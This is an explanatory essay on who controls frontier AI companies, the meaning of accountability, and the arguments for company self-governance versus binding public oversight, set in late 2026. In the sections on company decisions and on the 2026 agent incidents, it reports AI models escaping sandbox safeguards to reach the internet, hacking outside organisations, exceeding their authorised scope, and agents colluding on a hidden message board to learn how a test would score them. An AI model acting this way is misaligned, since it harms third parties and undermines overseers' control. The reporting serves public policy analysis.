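# Private control or public accountability for frontier AI, and how multi-stakeholder standard-setting works

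## Who builds frontier AI and what it means to hold them to account

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, though nobody designed it for any one of these jobs. The best-known examples are the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a few companies can afford to make such models. Governments, the companies and their critics disagree over who should set the rules for them and who should be able to stop them. The answers range from leaving the companies in charge, through rules that industry and outsiders draft together, to binding public oversight and public ownership.

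In the United States, unease about private power over AI crosses party lines. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes senators from both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican, says a handful of companies are assembling "a concentration of capital, information, and political power" unprecedented in the country. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, says the big technology companies have "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy". It is harder to agree on how to hold the companies accountable for their use of that power.

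### The companies and their owners

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build large models, and so does Elon Musk's xAI, which has merged with his rocket company SpaceX. DeepSeek is among the leading Chinese developers.

Anthropic's ownership is the best documented, because the company had to publish a prospectus to list on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon then held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Both also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell their own rival models. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however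 much computing it uses. It concedes in the prospectus that these overlapping roles create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

But the Amazon and Google shares carry no votes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through their own company, one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. All the ordinary voting shares together carry the other 49.9%. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of the board. Its five trustees are supposed to be independent and to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

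OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Under the arrangement announced in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation then owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors 47%. Those figures predate several large investments. Amazon committed $50 billion in February 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The November round added $11 billion. Sam Altman, who runs the company, has no direct stake in it, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*.

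Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two rivals share several of their largest backers. States have also bought stakes as ordinary investors. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, Singapore's state fund, GIC, has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic.

### What the companies decide alone

In the United States, companies do not need a public body's approval to train or release a frontier model, so their executives and boards make the most consequential choices.

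The first of these choices is whether and when to train a model, which means running the long computation that produces it from data. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and "alignment", the fit between what a model does and what its makers intend. He said no incident had forced the delay. OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports both decisions and OpenAI's remark that its pause hurt it competitively.

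Companies also decide what to do with a finished model that nobody outside has seen. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable successors. Anthropic chose that period itself, and Amodei evidently thinks it too short for the industry as a whole. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, says that in an essay published the same day he suggested Congress consider a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that waits on its own loses time while its competitors carry on.

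A third issue is release and outside access. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and instead offered it to about 50 vetted partners. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) grants that this may well have been the responsible choice, but she objects that a single firm made such an important decision with no public deliberation and no accountability structure. Since June, a voluntary scheme has allowed companies to give the US government up to 30 days of early access to certain models.

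California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, but much of what the public knows about unreleased models is what companies chose to disclose. For example, Anthropic announced on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Companies also write the rules for how their models should behave and decide whose advice to take on those rules.

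Employees can object to any of this, but they may not succeed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* essay in which Jasmine Sun reports that some Anthropic staff asked whether the company should stop training better models, and that Amodei turned the suggestion down.

All this describes American companies. Stanger notes that in China, the Cyberspace Administration reviews models before they reach the public and privately negotiates the real terms with a few national champions.

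### What accountability requires

People stretch the word "accountability" to cover openness, fairness, good service and much else. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, compared it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue, and a forum, which the actor must answer to. The forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

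Scholars dispute whether the last element is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who think a sanction must be possible, even if it is never imposed, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", since an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress, and a forum can reward as well as blame. Consequences include fines, forced resignations, bad publicity and vetoes over the actor's decisions. A body other than the forum may impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

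Companies often offer transparency and participation, but neither meets this definition of accountability. Publishing a document may give a forum the material it needs, but it does not ensure that anyone in particular scrutinises it. Consulting people before a decision may improve the decision and its legitimacy, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense involves judging conduct afterwards. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how AI companies have consulted the public. Meta has piloted citizen assemblies, and Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for Claude's "constitution", the written principles that guide the model. They argue that the company usually keeps control of the agenda in such exercises and of what happens to the recommendations.

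Bovens wrote about officials of the European Union, who exercise public power, but his definition of accountability does not depend on delegation. It can therefore cover a private company even if the public never delegated anything to it. Courts, for example, hold people to account who are not their agents. The definition also allows an obligation that the actor has imposed on itself, such as a voluntary audit, provided that the actor is not free to give whatever account it pleases. So an AI company's voluntary arrangements could qualify, depending on the facts of each one.

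Four questions bring out those facts for any arrangement:

1. Who gets the information? An explanation owed to a particular forum counts for more than a general announcement.
2. Who may question? The forum needs to be able to ask for what the company left out and to challenge what it put in.
3. Who decides? Somebody has to judge whether the conduct was acceptable, and in some arrangements the same body can also block the next step.
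4. What follows from failure? The answer may be a fine, a halt, a dismissal, embarrassment or nothing.

Facebook established its Oversight Board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for content decisions, with funding that eventually exceeded $200 million. The board received cases, could question the company about them and could overturn its decisions on individual posts, but the company kept the power to set the rules. In January 2025, as Stanger recounts, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. She concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also controls what the overseer may review, and for how long.

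### From company discretion to public ownership

Under company discretion, a firm writes the rules, changes them and judges its own compliance, as Facebook does with its speech rules. Under self-regulation, an industry does this collectively. American film studios, for example, rate their films for age through their trade association, though no federal law requires it. Under co-regulation, the state sets the aims. European Union law requires toys to be safe, private standards bodies write the detailed tests for hazards such as small parts and flammability, and public authorities police the market. Under binding regulation, a public authority both makes and enforces the rules. A drug company, for example, must get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine. Under public ownership, the state runs the enterprise itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for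 example, is a federal corporation that has generated electricity since the 1930s.

Institutions do not always fit one of these descriptions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, which makes it look like self-regulation, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules.

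Ownership and accountability are separate matters, so moving along the range from company to state does not necessarily bring more accountability. Private shareholders own the drug company, but it must still give its trial results to a regulator that can demand more data, refuse approval or take a medicine off the market. The Soviet state owned the Mayak plutonium plant, where a tank of radioactive waste exploded in 1957. The government did not admit to the accident until 1989, and no court, parliament or newspaper in the country could make it do so. Stanger raises a milder form of the problem in Washington, where a classified process determines which AI models fall under the voluntary early-access scheme, so outsiders can hardly question the rules.

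Within companies, the OpenAI Foundation's power to replace directors is a real consequence in Bovens's sense, as is the power of Anthropic's trust. But when OpenAI's structure took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the board of the company that the Foundation oversees. A forum made up largely of the people it is meant to judge is a weak answer to the third question, even if its formal powers are strong.

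### Standards, laws, policies and pledges

Much confusion in the debate comes from treating four kinds of document as equivalent. The sentence "An outside auditor will examine the model before release" could appear in any of them, but how binding it was would depend on the document.

| Document | Who writes it | Who must follow it | Who can change it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
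| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body, by a set procedure | Nobody, unless a law, contract or customer demands it | The standards body, by its procedure | Lost certification or sales; legal penalties only where a law relies on the standard |
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with its authority | Everyone within its scope | The legislature or regulator | Fines, court orders, bans |
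| Company policy | The company | The company's own staff | The company, at any time | Whatever the company chooses, unless a law or contract gives others a claim |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies, alone or with a government | The signatories, as a matter of honour | The signatories, who can also withdraw | Bad publicity; possibly a legal claim if the pledge misled people |

A technical standard specifies how to make a product, carry out a process or run a test. The encryption standards that Anthropic's models probed are technical standards because they set out a method that anyone can implement and check. Anthropic's 14-day wait, by contrast, is a company policy.

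### How matters stand in December 2026

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. Tam's *United States* lists several pending bipartisan bills, along with state requirements, some of which take effect only in 2027 or 2028.

In July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. Hassabis modelled his proposed standards body on FINRA. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and on 29 September leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge.

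On 18 November, California published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that called for mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdown powers. The next day, a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, came out and Anthropic listed on the stock market.

On 30 November Amodei asked for the government to have authority to block training or releases, and OpenAI's leaders asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would make the rules favour the large companies they are supposed to restrain.

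On 3 December White House officials met the signatories of the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and that each will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date.

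## The case for leaving frontier AI to companies

The serious case for leaving frontier AI to companies is that they should decide for themselves what to train and release, under the ordinary law that governs any business, because new public controls would do more harm than good. Hardly anyone argues that they should answer to nobody. Five arguments support this case, though some of the people who make them best reject the conclusion. Several of the five draw on Amodei, who nonetheless wants Congress to regulate his company. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

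### What developers know

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. A criminal's ability to use a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Careful training, and researchers who can examine the model's internal workings, make it less likely that people will lose control of it. Outsiders don't start with that knowledge, and a regulator without it may demand tests that are easy to describe but reveal little. Governments would also struggle to hire people who have it. Amodei's critic Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions that Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs paying around $400,000.

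But outsiders can learn a good deal if a company gives them access. Anthropic invited researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, to review its internal data and interview its staff. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it.

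I think the argument justifies having developers do much of the testing, but not giving them the final say. Similarly, we don't let airlines investigate their own crashes, even though they know their aircraft better than accident investigators do.

### Rules that age

Holden Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that early regulation may be ill-conceived, because the main risks of AI are speculative and poorly understood, and research alone could take decades to produce a mature way of managing them. He has the same worry about premature pressure to follow voluntary standards. He would rather have companies develop safety measures as they develop products, by releasing an early version and improving it. His example is the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises certain protections if a model shows a certain dangerous ability.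 Such commitments are vague at first, and he suggests that critics judge them less by their rigour than by how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions.

This is a good argument against writing technical tests into a statute. But a law can require companies to assess risks and act on the results while leaving the tests to a body that can revise them quickly. Karnofsky himself wants policymakers to encourage fast development and continuous revision rather than stay out.

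Freedom to revise also helps a company that finds a promise inconvenient. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models and groups those safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without having published everything it had promised about level 4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4, though not the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. The company may have learned that its original plan was a poor one, but it is hard for an outsider to tell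 that apart from backing down.

### Liability, customers and reputation

Amodei has long said that safety is good for business. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. Companies also face penalties under existing law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, says its AI enforcement focuses on companies whose products fall short of their marketing. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) adds that he has dropped what he calls his predecessors' practice of pursuing AI applications merely because someone could use them illegally.

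The argument is that a bank won't buy a system that leaks its data, people who are harmed can sue, and an insurer who expects to pay their claims will charge a careless developer more. A company with a bad reputation also loses staff. These pressures don't require an official to predict which risk will matter.

These pressures can be large. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But Meta had resisted shareholder activists on the subject for years before that. How much the law deters also depends on who enforces it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, thinks the agency could use its existing powers much more aggressively, according to Karpf. She called the companies' own efforts "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses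 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

The argument that lawsuits and customers will keep companies careful works for everyday harms, but not for the rare catastrophes that dominate the debate about frontier AI. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds that amount, and insurers cap what they will cover. Customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A firm that buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra so that a stranger cannot use the same model to design a weapon. Amodei wants regulation on top of existing liability for roughly this reason, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough.

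### The race to the top

Amodei also has a more ambitious theory, which he calls the "race to the top", of how competition could make the whole industry safer. It works mainly through hiring. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety research once Anthropic publishes it. He admits there is a tension, because the mechanism works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

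AI companies copy each other's commitments. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading developers released their own versions, as Obsolete notes. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI made the same promise.

It is less clear that hiring explains any of this, since the whole industry was under public pressure at the time. Mowshowitz points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise X whether or not they care about it, which could mislead rivals who later hear the praise. He also reports that the promise about evaluators was only partly kept. Both companies let evaluators in, but neither gave them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. And he thinks Anthropic is racing towards both safer practices and superintelligence,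 which is a bad trade-off if the best practices that result are still not safe enough.

To test the theory, somebody would have to name a practice in advance, record when each rival adopted it, and check whether adoption followed the loss of recruits and customers or a new law or scandal. The practice should also require a real sacrifice, such as holding back a finished model, which can lose a company its lead, rather than just publishing a policy. Rivals should also keep the practice even if Anthropic drops it, because otherwise the same mechanism could lead everyone to lower their standards again. Amodei's essay does not identify the practices or the companies in his hiring story, so nobody can check it this way. For now, there is decent evidence that companies copy policies and promises, but little that they copy behaviour requiring a real sacrifice.

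### Who gains from compliance costs

In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rival companies could discuss slowing down. Ferguson responded a few days later at Georgetown University, saying that if companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at once, "all of my alarm bells go off". He accused them of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. His charge is often shortened to the claim that safety rules are a "moat", or lasting protection against competitors. That word appears in the blog AI Central's paraphrase of his view, not in the remarks quoted from Georgetown.

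The economic basis for the charge is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more on a small company. A compliance programme costing $10 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is $10 million in under an hour and a half. AI Central applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord. The signatories already have the safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight that the Accord calls for. If Congress later turned it into law, their smaller competitors would have to build all of this from scratch.

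I made up the $10 million figure, however, and real ones are hard to find. The charge is plausible, but neither the reported remarks of Ferguson and his allies nor AI Central's post includes an estimate of what safety rules would cost a small developer compared with a large one.

There is also reason to doubt that compliance keeps newcomers out. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and a company that can afford to compete at that level can afford an auditor. Ferguson himself said in August that competition between model developers was "pretty ferocious" and that he saw greater risks in chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast. But he added that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. If that continues, compliance costs will matter more.

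Lawmakers can deal with much of the problem by exempting small companies. California's frontier AI law, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The charge is therefore a strong objection to rules that ignore a company's size and to letting the leading companies write the rules, but a weak one to public regulation in general. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, shares Ferguson's suspicion of the waiver, but he objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" making the rules, which leaving frontier AI to the companies would hardly solve.

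### Delay and China

Amodei writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The fear is that an American delay would not slow down China, whose government might use the same systems to dominate its rivals and its own people. Amodei makes this point in arguing that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable". Others extend it to any rule that slows American companies.

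The larger the United States' lead over China, the more delay it can tolerate. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead, and repeated delays could use up all of it if China kept its pace. But the United States can also slow China down, such as by restricting exports of advanced chips, and Amodei thinks the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei's estimate. Chinese developers face delays too, because their government reviews models before release.

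Some delays may protect the lead. Anthropic used part of its own delay to make its models' weights harder to steal. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are needed to run a copy of it, so a thief who got them could catch up without developing a comparable model.

The argument succeeds against an indefinite American halt while China continues, but it is much weaker against a review that takes a few weeks. It applies equally when a company delays voluntarily, so it has little bearing on whether a company or a public authority should decide whether to delay.

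### Who can remove whom

Opponents of public controls can point to checks in the companies' own structures. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the public benefit named in its charter. This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety but does little to compel them to do so, because only shareholders can sue over a failure to strike the balance. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, as Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports.

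Anthropic's second check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose power to elect a majority of the board is limited. According to Head Topics, the Trust alone fills three of the board's seven seats. Shareholders fill another three, which in practice means the founders do, because they hold a majority of the general vote. The Trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and Head Topics expects the founders to control the committee. In a dispute with the founders, the Trust therefore could not put together a majority without their cooperation.

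KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the Trust has so much formal power over the board that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee, which limits the Trust's power.

| Who | Whom they can remove | Main limit |
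|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | The three directors it elects alone | Needs consent to remove the seventh director; cannot dismiss the chief executive |
| Anthropic's founders | The three directors elected by shareholders | Any four of the seven founders decide how to cast their joint vote |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | Nobody, unless the founders agree | Hold less than half of the general vote |
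| OpenAI Foundation | Every director of OpenAI Group | Its own board consists largely of the same people |

The Trust has power over Amodei only through the board (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post written shortly before the listing. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company only once enough of the founders have left, and he thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

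### What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had the kind of power Anthropic's Trust lacks. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. In November 2023 they fired Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Several venture capitalists and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also pressed for his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that the staff held valuable shares, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty. Altman was back after five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

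The directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive, but the company depended on its staff and investors, who could force the board to reverse the decision. The public can't rely on a check that staff and investors can overturn within a week, even if the directors were wrong or explained themselves badly.

Anthropic's clients and investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President". That is reassuring for investors who want stability, but bad news for anyone who hoped the Trust could stop a reckless chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a similar crisis was still possible there.

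### What Anthropic's listing changed

A stock market listing usually gives investors more power over managers, but Anthropic designed its listing to prevent that. Public shareholders can never outvote the founders, as Wise notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. Shareholders will therefore find it hard to stop the founders from putting safety before profit, or profit before safety.

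Anthropic also faces commercial pressure because its employees own shares and because it needs vast sums for computing, much of which it has already promised to spend. Mowshowitz says that the business plan in the prospectus centres on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also finds that the prospectus downplays both the dangers and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Karpf accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

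The listing did bring one outside check. A company that makes false statements in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties, so Anthropic now has a strong legal reason to be truthful in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and later filings. But securities law only protects investors from being misled, and doesn't require the company to be safe.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence for trusting the companies is that they held back several times in 2026 when no law required it. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI also paused much of its training that month. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month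 model lead" as a result. The delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, followed on 30 November. Amodei called it a substantial concession, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the last of these pauses happened. Outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see when training begins. The prospectus partly supports Anthropic's account. In October, before the listing, the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and a false statement there would have been legally risky. But this also means that part of the November announcement was not new. Anthropic also kept releasing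 products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

It is also unclear what the delay cost. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though it does suggest that they weren't alarmed.

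I think these episodes show that the executives now in charge will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, so a critic who says that companies never do so is wrong. They are much weaker evidence for leaving the decision with companies in future, because the company that starts a pause can also end it. Anthropic's original scaling policy came close to a standing commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes its statement that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran safeguards, and notes that people compared this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast. But unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself, a company can release itself by rewriting its policy.

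A pause would be more convincing if the company published the start date and the conditions for restarting in advance, and an outsider confirmed that the conditions had been met. It would be more convincing still if the company kept pausing while a competitor overtook it. Anthropic's 14-day wait on new models is a useful test. It exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic currently decides which projects count as safety work.

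## The case for binding public oversight

Under binding public oversight, companies would still own and build frontier models, but a public authority could demand information from them, judge their conduct and stop a dangerous model. The pauses of 2026 depended on who ran the companies and what they could afford, and supporters of public oversight want protection that doesn't depend on either. Much of their evidence comes from several accidents that year in which AI systems attacked organisations that had no part in the companies' tests.

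### The agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Companies measure how well agents can hack by letting them attack practice systems. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in such a test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a public library of AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public in late July and later acknowledged that the agents had accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

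METR published its own investigation on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be working in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest break-in happened in April, Anadolu Agency reported, so the public learned of it three months or more afterwards. One model also uploaded a malicious program to a public code library, and the program ran on 15 systems. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a similar mistake, MeriTalk reported. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites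 during the summer, according to the Associated Press.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and cost little. He worries, though, that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is only a worry, but the incidents do show that testing a model before release can harm third parties. A law that covered only released models would have missed these incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for disclosing them, but Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether there were others.

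### Harm to people outside the contract

A contract between an AI developer and its customer settles who pays if something goes wrong between them. Hugging Face had no such contract covering OpenAI's test. Costs that fall on outsiders, which economists call externalities, lead companies to take too few precautions. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $2 million of expected harm to the developer and $50 million to outsiders. The safeguard is worth buying, but a developer that counts only its own losses won't buy it. The law can require the developer to do so.

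One reply is that third parties can already sue AI developers. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, would rely on the courts for the next few years. It would let developers build models as they see fit, but require large developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks.

As already described, lawsuits are limited when damage exceeds what a company can pay. They also require the victim to know whom to sue. Hugging Face knew about the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and a less forthcoming developer might have kept quiet. Liability therefore works much better if somebody can compel disclosure, and Ball partly accepts this in his own plan.

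### Why a careful company falls behind

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each either delay their next model for safety work or press on. They split $20 billion in profit evenly if they make the same choice. If only one delays, it gets $4 billion and its rival gets $16 billion. Each company that presses on adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost each company $10 billion and the public $100 billion. Each company therefore loses an expected $1 billion for every company that presses on. The table gives their expected profits in billions of dollars.

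| | B delays | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 15 |
| **A presses on** | A earns 15, B earns 3 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A earns $5 billion more by pressing on, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore press on and earn $8 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had delayed. The public bears an expected loss of $20 billion that it would have avoided if both had delayed.

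A fine of more than $5 billion for pressing on would make delay the better choice if every offender had to pay it. If the authority caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. The two companies could also agree to delay, but each would still gain by cheating, and antitrust law might forbid the agreement.

These numbers are hypothetical, and real companies don't always behave this way. Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down alone in 2026, presumably because they cared about safety, their reputations or their staff. But even if a company would gladly delay alongside its rivals, it needs to know what they are doing. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A public inspector could find out which standards each developer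 follows.

The harder objection is that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so the same table could describe two countries. A domestic rule would then solve only part of the problem, though possibly a large part. On Amodei's figures, American companies are usually closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors, so much of the pressure to hurry comes from rivals that Congress can regulate.

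### Who may accept a risk

Even a company that weighed every risk correctly would be deciding for other people, most of whom never agreed to the risk and cannot avoid it. Someone who refuses to use ChatGPT can still lose access to their hospital in an AI-assisted cyberattack. Supporters of binding oversight argue that people who cannot refuse a serious risk should have some say over who may impose it. In a democracy, they have that say through laws made by representatives they can vote out.

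In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that dominant companies of earlier industrial eras had great economic influence, but the authority to set market rules stayed largely in public hands. Banks, hospitals and schools are now coming to depend on a few companies' models, so those companies' decisions about design, access and price have some of the effects of public rules. The companies accept part of this argument. Amodei writes that society "must have a say", and OpenAI says that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer".

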